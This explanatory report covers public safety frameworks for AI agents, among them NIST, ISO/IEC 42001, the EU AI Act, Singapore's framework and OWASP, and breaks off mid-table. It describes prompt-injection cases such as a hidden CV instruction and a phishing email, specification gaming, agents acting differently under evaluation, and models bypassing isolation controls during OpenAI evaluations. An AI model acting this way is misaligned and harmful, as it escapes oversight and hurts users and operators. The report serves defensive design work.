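# Public safety frameworks for AI agents and their use in early architecture decisions

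## What an AI agent is made of and where it can go wrong

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers and automate office work. Governments, standards bodies and security groups have published frameworks for the people who build and run agents. Each framework is a reusable set of risks, duties or safeguards. Much of the content concerns ordinary design choices, such as what the agent may read, what it may change and when it has to stop and wait for a person. Developers make many of these choices before the first version runs, whether or not they think of them as safety decisions.

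Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus definition of an AI agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a minimal definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which requires at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. This discretion distinguishes an agent from a conventional script, because the model picks the next step while the program is running instead of following an order that a programmer fixed in advance.

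### The parts

A language model alone takes in text, produces text and stops. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that it becomes an agent only when surrounding software adds at least a memory that carries state from one call to the next and tools for acting on the world. They call this software the harness.

An assistant that handles a user's travel, for example, can read and search the user's mail, reserve flights through a booking service and charge a stored card.

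| Part | What it does | In the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads text and produces text, including requests to use a tool | Picks one flight out of forty search results |
| Harness | Assembles what the model reads, runs its tool calls, enforces limits | Sends the reservation to the booking service, or refuses to |
| Tools | Functions and outside services within the agent's reach | Mailbox search, flight booking, card payment |
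| Memory | Keeps information between steps or between sessions | The user's seat preference and passport name |
| Planner | Breaks the goal into steps | Find the dates, compare fares, book, pay |
| Credentials | Keys or tokens that prove to a service who is calling | Access tokens for the mailbox and the card |

The planner is often not a separate piece of software. IMDA treats planning as something the model learns in training, while Gertler and colleagues describe production systems that store the task structure separately from the conversation. Credentials deserve more scrutiny than they usually get because, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, many agents inherit them from a person or another system, which makes it hard to establish afterwards who did what.

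Most agents also carry standing instructions, a text that describes the model's role and limits. Gertler and colleagues stress that these instructions are only context the model reads, and that a mandatory check needs code outside the model's discretion. The travel assistant's model will probably follow the instruction "never spend more than 500 euros", but a harness that rejects every payment above 500 euros enforces the limit even if the model doesn't comply. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists "deterministic handlers" as an optional part of a harness, meaning ordinary code for the steps too sensitive to leave to the model.

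The harness affects an agent's test scores. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of programming tasks, the same model (Claude Opus 4.5) solved 2% of 50 tasks in one harness and 12% in another, or roughly one task against six. Gertler and colleagues caution that the comparison did not equalise computing effort, so the sixfold ratio is unreliable. Their broader point that a score reflects the model and harness together is better supported, and it applies to safety too.

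### One request through the loop

Suppose the user asks the assistant to book a flight to a conference whose dates are somewhere in the mailbox. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) follows a cycle that fits this case. It first loads the standing instructions and the list of tools, then builds the context, which is the text the model will read on this call, and passes it to the model. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool, here a mailbox search for the conference's name.

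So far the model has only produced text that names a tool and its inputs, and nothing has happened outside the system. The harness runs the search with the mailbox credential, adds the messages it finds to the context, checks whether the context has grown too long and needs compressing, and calls the model again. The context now contains the dates, so the model outputs a request for a flight search. The harness adds the results to the context, and the model outputs a request for a reservation, then one for a payment. The cycle ends when the model outputs an answer instead of another tool request.

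Two features of this loop cause much of the trouble. Each tool result feeds into the model's next decision, so anyone who emails the user supplies part of what the model reads before it books and pays. The model's tool requests take effect only when the harness runs them, so the harness is the natural place to set limits.

A chatbot built on the same model might find the same flight and write out an itinerary, but a person would then have to book it. NIST limited its request to systems whose actions cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and excluded ordinary chatbots. An agent's success is also judged by those changes. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a flight-booking agent that may end by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A user can ignore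 a wrong sentence in a chat, but a wrong reservation has to be cancelled, and some actions can't be undone. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be rescheduled, with one that sends email to outside parties.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is what the agent can do, given its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how much the agent decides for itself how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and how closely a person is involved. The travel assistant could have a wide action space but little autonomy, if the user approves every step, or a narrow action space within which it makes every decision itself.

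### Four security terms

*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's reply to NIST, says that agents change core assumptions about the separation of code from data, the boundaries of authority and predictable execution. Four terms, most of them older than language models, help describe the consequences.

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows an instruction in text that it should treat only as data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the CV for interview. This is indirect injection, because the applicant only writes something the system will later process and never uses the system directly. SQL injection is an older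 attack that uses a web form to insert commands into a database. Developers can prevent it completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Existing defences only make it less likely.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its own permissions on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a statistics file. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write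 because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them separate. The travel assistant has the same problem when it reads a stranger's email while holding the user's card. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends judging the stakes by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

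Least privilege limits those stakes. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, writes that every program should have the least privilege it needs to do its job, and credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. A calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, when it needs only those of the person asking, breaks the principle. That example comes from *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), joint guidance published on 1 May by ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

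Blast radius is the most damage that one failed or hijacked component can do. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling add-on in a customer-support agent and, because nothing separates the agents from each other, moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds. Gertler and colleagues add that a sandbox (a technical boundary around what a process can reach) and a permission rule (what it may do inside that boundary without asking) fail independently. For example, an agent in a sound sandbox can still delete the files it was supposed to work on.

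### Attackers, mistakes and unwanted methods

NIST's request covers outside attacks, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and models that cause harm without any tampering. It helps agent designers to divide the last group further, because an agent that gets the date wrong needs a different fix from one that finds a forbidden shortcut.

Attackers cause some failures deliberately, and they will keep trying. The agencies behind the joint guidance describe a phishing email with instructions that lead a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Gertler and colleagues report a similar weakness in a real product that connected the code editor Cursor to the database service Supabase. The agent handled user text and trusted commands in one stream, so a user's words could trigger database operations that only the agent had permission to run.

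An agent can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. IMDA mentions appointments booked on the wrong date, and an invented stock figure that leads later steps to order far too much or too little. The same agent also often produces different outcomes under identical conditions, which *RFC AI Agent Security*, a reply to NIST from Princeton, treats as a security problem in its own right. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that three in a row succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. One successful demonstration of the travel assistant is therefore weak evidence that it will book trips reliably.

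An agent can also pursue its task competently by a method nobody wanted, which is usually called specification gaming. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise a server's uptime and which turns off security updates because they require restarts. People can disagree about whether a method is unwanted. In an airline-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic judged that it had served the user better, though an airline might disagree.

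Agent failures can have much more serious consequences than an error over a fare rule. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, the company's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and systems belonging to others. The evaluations ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary follow-up result from OpenAI that a production harness and its instructions could reduce the measured tendency to attack out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. The figure applies to one evaluation, and Gertler and colleagues do not treat it as a general safety multiplier.

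Some safeguards work against only one of these sources. A filter for malicious emails, for example, does not catch a wrong date. Limits on access can protect against more than one. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because it has write access to the whole file system. A clumsy plan could have led the agent to delete the same logs with no insider involved. Without that write access, the agent could not have deleted them in either case.

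### Why early decisions matter

The six agencies write that securing these systems "begins at the design stage", and IMDA wants organisations to set an agent's boundaries at the planning stage. The reasoning is clearest for permissions. In the agencies' procurement scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and reviews that access only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output, so anyone who later wants to narrow the access has to find out what depends on it.

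Hardy had experienced this with a compiler whose code was correct when written but became wrong when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission. Each new clause in the access rules either created holes in programs that had been secure or broke programs that had a legitimate need for access. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators.

Data paths are also hard to change later. If a single model reads strangers' emails and also holds the payment tool, separating the two after the system is built means splitting one agent into two and deciding what may pass between them. At the design stage, it only means changing a diagram. A third choice that is hard to change is where to enforce rules. IMDA advises designers to block a forbidden tool through access controls rather than rely on a prompt that tells the agent not to use it. Its cautionary case is OpenClaw,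 an open-source personal assistant that launched with limited security controls. IMDA recommends system-level approval steps for it because an agent may bypass or "forget" a prompt. Adding a rule is a small change if every tool call already passes through one checkpoint, but if each tool has its own direct connection, someone has to rewrite them all.

David C fears that language models will repeat the history of database injection. The technique became public knowledge in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were at the core of many websites and few had protections. Better defaults arrived only after a decade of breaches. His analogy and Hardy's story both suggest that late changes are costly, but neither gives a figure for the cost.

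Some design decisions should not be fixed early. Anthropic's engineers observe in *Scaling Managed Agents* that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve. They had added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its context limit. Such workarounds should be easy to remove. A limit on who can spend the user's money is different because the reason for it still holds when models become more capable.

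### Law, standard, guidance, catalogue

A framework's demands on a designer depend on what kind of document it is. A law binds everyone within its scope, and an authority can enforce it. The EU's AI Act is the best-known example, and Colorado and South Korea also have AI laws. Gertler and colleagues find that these laws contain documentation duties that apply to agents but no common format for recording how a harness is set up, so a designer can have a legal obligation and very little technical direction on how to meet it.

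A certifiable standard sets requirements that an independent auditor can check before issuing a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is an example. Organisations can choose whether to adopt it unless a law or contract requires it. The certificate covers the organisation's management system and does not show that a particular travel assistant is safe.

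Voluntary guidance carries no penalties and offers no certification. Examples include the joint guidance, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the Singapore framework. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from Singapore's digital ministry, presents the Singapore framework as guidance that recommends measures. Such documents are often the most concrete about agents, perhaps because they do not have to hold up in court.

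A threat catalogue lists ways in which systems fail or come under attack. The security community OWASP publishes a Top 10 for agentic applications, which FINOS reproduces in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Its entries include "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Memory & Context Poisoning". The list also suggests countermeasures, but its main use is to help a team work out how each threat would play out in its own design. The joint guidance recommends OWASP's material and MITRE ATLAS, a similar catalogue, for that exercise. It also warns that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models concentrate on weaknesses of the model and may miss attacks that only an agent makes possible.

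## General AI risk frameworks: NIST, ISO and the EU AI Act

The best-known general AI frameworks are NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), the certifiable standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the EU's AI Act. All three were completed between January 2023 and the summer of 2024, before agents became common products. Designers therefore have to work out how the frameworks apply to agents that take actions such as paying for flights or deleting files.

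### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers any engineered system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs "influencing real or virtual environments", which clearly includes agents. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, an entry on a software architecture site, describes the framework as a risk management process rather than a fixed set of controls. The process has four functions, and an unsigned summary called *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories within them. A small team is unlikely to work through all 72 before it has a prototype, but each function can produce a short document that changes the design.

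The Govern function concerns the organisation, and NIST applies it at every stage. For the travel assistant, the company should use it to name the person who may decide that the agent gets a payment card and the person who may switch the agent off. The company should also set its own risk tolerance, such as the largest wrong payment it is prepared to absorb, since NIST does not set one.

Map establishes the context. In a few lines, the team can state that the assistant books economy flights in Europe for one company's employees, finds the dates in their work email and pays with a company card. Writing this down can raise useful questions, such as whether the agent could get the dates from the calendar instead of the mailbox. The team also lists everyone the agent affects, including people who don't use it. Clients who write to an employee never agreed to have software read their messages,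 and any of them could plant an instruction in one. By the end of Map, the team should know enough to make a first decision on whether to build the agent.

In the Measure function, the team turns the mapped risks into tests, starting with the most serious, and records which risks it cannot measure. It might count how often the assistant books the right dates in fifty repeated runs, and how many of a hundred planted emails lead to a payment. These tests affect the architecture because someone has to build a test mailbox and a fake payment service, and the harness has to let the team swap them in for the real ones.

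In the Manage function, the team decides whether to go ahead. If three of the hundred planted emails produce a payment, the team could stop the project, accept the risk, or remove the agent's access to the card and let the user pay on the airline's own page. The framework calls for a decision and a record of the remaining risk, but it has no rule for choosing, so two competent teams could follow it and build quite different assistants.

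### Revision, profiles and the change from AI to SI

Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is still current in late 2026, but NIST is revising it, according to the framework's web page. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would not affect an agent's tools or permissions.

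NIST has published further guidance for agent designers in profiles, which adapt a framework to one technology or sector. The generative AI profile of July 2024 covers twelve risks, including confabulation (false content that a model states confidently), information security and dependence on outside suppliers. Under information security, it describes indirect prompt injection. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note outlining what a planned profile on critical infrastructure will cover.

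*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a profile of a different NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, so a team should treat it as a preview. It also mentions "control overlays" in preparation, which would adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. Overlays are closer to what an engineer can build than anything in the AI RMF, and NIST's work on agents draws on them.

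The US federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reported in November in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's AI topic page, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. An "SI agent" in a federal document is an AI agent, whatever its capabilities. The Commerce Department had already renamed NIST's US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

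### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The standard covers an AI management system "within the context of an organization" (ISO/IEC, 2026). A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, reviews and records that a company uses to run part of its work. An auditor checks that the company has and follows a process for specifying, testing and monitoring its AI systems, but does not check whether the travel assistant refuses a payment above 500 euros.

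The standard's annex lists controls, and the organisation selects those that fit its risks and justifies any it leaves out. Those that affect design cover assessing a system's effects on people, writing down its requirements, documenting design choices, testing, recording event logs and dividing responsibilities with suppliers. A team that adopts them early will at least have decided, before the first incident, what its agent logs. But because the organisation selects its own controls, it could give an agent access to a whole mailbox, record the risk, have a manager accept it and probably still pass the audit.

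The certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act either. According to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act's final text. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the standard with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. BSI found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities, and only process-level requirements on design and testing. European bodies adopted the standard in March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001, but this does not by itself allow companies that follow it to presume they comply with the Act. They may do so only if they follow a *harmonised* standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal for that purpose.

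The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, also covers the provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert dates its harmonised status to 14 October 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, records that the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October 2026, after the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A company building a high-risk agent today can therefore follow a harmonised standard for its paperwork and management, but not yet for its logs or its stop function.

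### The AI Act duties that shape architecture

Most of the EU AI Act's design duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, or if it has a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. A travel assistant is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants is, and four of the duties would affect how a team builds it.

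Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible before relying on warnings and instructions. If the screening agent does not need to send rejection letters, this order favours leaving out the email tool over telling the model not to use it.

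Article 12 requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. It does not mention tool calls, but a record of only an agent's conversation would omit most of what matters, so the harness has to log each tool call with its inputs and result.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises these requirements as naive about agents, because they assume that an overseer can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. The criticism is convincing for agents that take hundreds of quick steps and for irreversible actions such as sending an email. It is weaker where the harness holds a consequential tool call until a person has seen it, because the action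 has not yet happened. The oversight duty is therefore a reason to build in such a stopping point from the start.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behaviour. Prompt injection fits that description. David C warns that nobody may ever fully prevent injection, but a provider can still comply because the article requires only an "appropriate" level. The provider is left to argue how much resistance is enough. Since the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

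### Provider, deployer and someone else's model

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in a professional capacity. If a start-up builds the travel assistant on a model it rents from a large developer, the start-up is the provider of the system and the developer is the provider of the model, and their duties differ. An employer that gives the assistant to its staff is a deployer, but a person who uses it to plan a holiday is neither a provider nor a deployer.

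According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer or another third party can later take on a provider's duties under Article 25 by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer could become a provider by reconfiguring a general office agent to rank job applicants.

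*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents for safety, considers an employee who has a general-purpose agent filter applications. It argues that the duties in Articles 9 to 17 fall on the agent's provider, because a user's involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. The Commission's draft partly supports this. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, and an exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the marketing contradicts it.

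But a provider can limit the purpose clearly across all its materials. *Boiling the Frog* therefore goes too far in suggesting that the draft could make every general-purpose model high-risk, especially as the classification applies to systems, not models. A provider that wants to exclude hiring would be wise to block that use in the product as well, since the draft gives weight to whether a use is feasible and foreseeable. The draft dates from May 2026 and is not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

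The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the models, tools, services or components in it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly prohibited that change. A provider can get these terms much more easily before choosing a model or a booking service than after building on one.

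The choice of model can also determine which regulator oversees a system. With some exceptions, the EU's AI Office has exclusive authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. A start-up that uses another company's model will normally deal with a national authority.

### Which duties apply now

The European Union adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, days before most of the high-risk rules it postponed would have started to apply. The Omnibus attributes the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready in time.

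| Applies from | Duty | Agents concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on eight practices, such as social scoring; measures to support staff's AI literacy | All |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers | Indirectly, those built on such models |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking generated content | Those that interact with people or generate content |
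| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generators already on the market before 2 August | Mainly those that produce images, video, audio or text |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | Those used in hiring or credit scoring, for example |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Those in medical devices, for example |

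In December 2026, the law requires the travel assistant to make clear that it is an AI system, but it does not yet require even a hiring agent to have the logs and human oversight described above. A hiring agent on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agents change often, and a new model or an added payment tool might well count as a significant change. A team that leaves out logging because of this grace period may have to add it with the first major upgrade.

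### Are general frameworks enough for an agent?

None of the three frameworks has a rule on delegated authority, meaning permission to act for a named user within a stated scope and time. They come closer to covering the other two features that make agents unusual.

| Framework | Tool calls | Chains of actions |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | No specific rule; the definition covers outputs that change an environment | Notes that risks can arise from interactions with other AI systems |
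| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only general controls on suppliers and logs | No specific rule |
| AI Act | Written agreements with tool suppliers, for high-risk systems | No specific article; the Commission's draft covers linked agents |

The Act also refers to tools in its rules for models. The European Commission explains in its answers on agents that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the model's developer. The Omnibus names "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the kinds of system that an assessment body is competent to check, and the entry creates no duty for a designer.

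The case for relying on general frameworks is that they already cover agents and can accommodate new facts about them. The Commission treats an agent as an AI system like any other. The AI governance company Enzai reads the Commission's draft guidelines as treating an agent that coordinates others towards a high-risk decision as one system together with its helpers, so a provider cannot avoid the duties by splitting the work among five agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses language-model tools that police forces use without common oversight or testing, and identifies this as the failure that Articles 9 and 14 are meant to prevent. General frameworks also cover questions that a security checklist can miss, such as who is affected and whether to build the agent at all. A team that mapped the travel assistant honestly would find the stranger's email and the stored card without guidance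 specific to agents.

Much depends on that honesty and on the team's knowledge of security. A team that has never heard of a confused deputy can complete all four functions of the AI RMF and still connect the mailbox and the card to the same model. The generative AI profile includes a warning about injection, but the four functions do not include a requirement to separate reading email from making payments.

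The AI Act has a different weakness. Outside regulated products, it classifies systems mainly by their use and hardly at all by what they can do. Software that only ranks CVs is high-risk, while an assistant that can read years of private mail and spend money is probably not. This classification makes sense for protecting people from unfair decisions, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a system could do if something went wrong.

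General frameworks also mostly cover one organisation at a time. Nugteren argues in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila that agents create accountability problems that such frameworks cannot address, citing a market crash in which algorithms briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion although no individual system malfunctioned. The crash involved trading algorithms rather than language-model agents, so it shows only that this kind of failure is possible. The AI Act's supplier agreements partly address the accountability problem when a company has chosen its suppliers in advance. But if an agent finds a new booking site while it is running, no such agreement covers that site, and none of the three frameworks specifies who pays if the booking goes wrong.

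## Guidance written specifically for agents

Three documents published between December 2025 and May 2026 deal only with AI agents: OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, the Singapore framework and the joint guidance from six cyber agencies. NIST also started an agent programme in February 2026, but most of its output is still in draft or planned. All of this material is voluntary, so a team can take what it needs. The documents recommend much of the same engineering but differ on how willing an organisation should be to use agents at all.

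### The joint guidance: low-risk tasks only

The strictest advice comes from the cyber agencies. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents, including dropping repetitive processes that have little value. The advice is for government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that design, build or run agents.

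The travel assistant would probably not qualify, because it reads private mail and spends money. A version that read only the user's calendar and proposed flights for the user to book would be more likely to qualify. The guidance does not define low risk. It recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so the organisation that wants the agent makes the judgement. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies behind the document, lists limits on access, layered defences, oversight and threat modelling in its release notice, but not the restriction to low-risk tasks. Someone who read only the notice could mistake the guidance for a security checklist and miss its advice about adoption.

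The agencies sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up, such as checking a permission once at start-up and relying on that result for every later call. Behaviour risks include forbidden shortcuts, misread instructions and deception. The agencies warn that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

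Structural risks come from the connections between components. In the agencies' scenario, a small coordination flaw makes agents hand unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some components fail, agents invent output that others accept as true, and one agent selects a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system. Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish which component caused an action. If planning, retrieval and execution agents all contribute to a wrongly approved payment and the logs are fragmented, an investigator may not be able to reconstruct the decision.

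These groups overlap. In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker abuses the agent's excessive privileges, and the logs look legitimate because they record every action under the agent's own identity. This failure belongs under both privilege and accountability. The groups are therefore more useful for checking whether a team has missed a risk than for assigning each risk to a single category.

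The recommended practices follow the stages of a system's life. The design practices are mainly for developers, the development practices for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation practices for vendors and operators. An architect who reads only the design practices would miss several later ones that depend on early choices. The rule that an agent must not be able to change its own privileges is under development, and the advice to run agents where they cannot write to the logs is under deployment. The operation practices include the rule that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a person must approve an action.

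Some of the practices concern actions that a low-risk agent should never take. For example, the agencies recommend that high-stakes actions require agreement among several agents and a person's approval. These controls may be a backstop, since the agencies also ask designers to prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities by itself. The agencies may also be allowing for organisations that already use agents for riskier work, since they note at the start of the document that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

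The agencies advise caution partly because nobody can yet test agents well enough. They say many current evaluation methods may be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real conditions, and that these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. This is a good reason to start small, but the guidance uses invented scenarios and has no figures on how often agents fail. It also doesn't explain how to judge when the field is mature enough, so an organisation that follows it literally will not know when it can move on to more sensitive work.

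### The Singapore framework and version 1.5

Singapore's framework is more open to agents. Josephine Teo, the country's digital minister, announced the first version at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, and MDDI said the approach sets guardrails while leaving space for innovation. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. It plans to keep revising the text, so a team that relies on the framework should record which version it used. The framework is intended for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

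IMDA's framework has four dimensions. The first is to assess and bound the risks before building. An organisation weighs the risks of a use case against its benefits, considering factors that would make a failure worse, such as access to sensitive data, or more likely, such as greater autonomy. It then limits the agent's tools, freedom and reach, and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. IMDA notes that a fixed workflow may serve some tasks better than an agent.

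The next part is to make humans meaningfully accountable. IMDA illustrates this with an application that drafts sections of internal reports at the professional services firm PwC Singapore. The use case owner is accountable for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain the guardrails, and subject specialists check the text before anyone relies on it. IMDA also asks organisations to set out duties in their supplier contracts. If a supplier cannot offer features such as logs of tool calls, the organisation should consider another product or a narrower use.

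The part on technical controls and processes covers building, testing, gradual release and monitoring. One of its cases tested whether users of an internal agent at the property company City Developments could get information they had no right to see. The consultancy Knovel ran the test using seven user accounts and four business areas. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and approached forbidden topics indirectly over several turns, for example by asking about a hotel's quarterly revenue from a property account. They then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. The framework does not report how much data leaked, but other teams could use the same method for any agent whose users have different permissions.

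Under the last part, end-user responsibility, organisations should tell people what an agent may do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They should also train employees who work with agents. Version 1.5 adds a warning that staff can lose the skills they would need if the agent became unavailable, especially where agents take over the entry-level tasks that new employees learn from. The joint guidance does not cover this risk.

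Version 1.5 also changes IMDA's description of an agent to include controls, logging and monitoring as core components alongside the model and its tools. An architecture diagram that omits them is therefore incomplete by IMDA's standard. A new section covers risks from several agents working together. For example, a support agent may offer refunds to resolve complaints while another agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Pricing agents from competing companies might also settle on higher prices without any instruction to collude. Researchers have studied this behaviour in pricing algorithms and are now studying it in language-model agents.

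IMDA has also added a comparison of types of control. It prefers limits in code to instructions in a prompt, but accepts that a model can be the better safeguard where nobody can write a fixed rule. Its example is harmful content, which takes many forms. IMDA now also recommends reviewing changes according to their risk. A refined prompt may need only a light check, but a new model or greater autonomy may need a full review.

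Most of the new case studies describe systems from the point of view of the organisations that built or use them, so they are better evidence that a control is feasible than that it works. The account of a test by Google and Singapore government agencies is more open about failures. The test used agents that operate a computer through its screen and browser, and one task was to help citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases (IMDA gives no percentage), the agent included personal details that the application did not need. According to its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes judged the details relevant or assumed that it had to include everything it had received. This kind of harmful mistake can happen without an attacker.

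### OWASP's ten risks and MITRE's attack techniques

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The list is for people who build agents, defend them or decide whether to use them. The security company Aikido identifies its guiding principle as "least agency", meaning that an agent should have only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This extends the principle of least privilege, which limits what an agent can access, to how much the agent can decide. For example, a 500-euro limit on the travel assistant's card restricts its privileges, while letting it choose only among flights the user has shortlisted restricts its agency.

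The table uses the travel assistant to illustrate each risk.

| Risk | What goes wrong | In the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted content changes what the agent is trying to do | An email makes it send the user's passport details to a stranger |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | It cancels every reservation when the user wanted to change one |
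| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Someone exploits the agent's credentials or excessive access | A leaked mailbox token opens years of mail |
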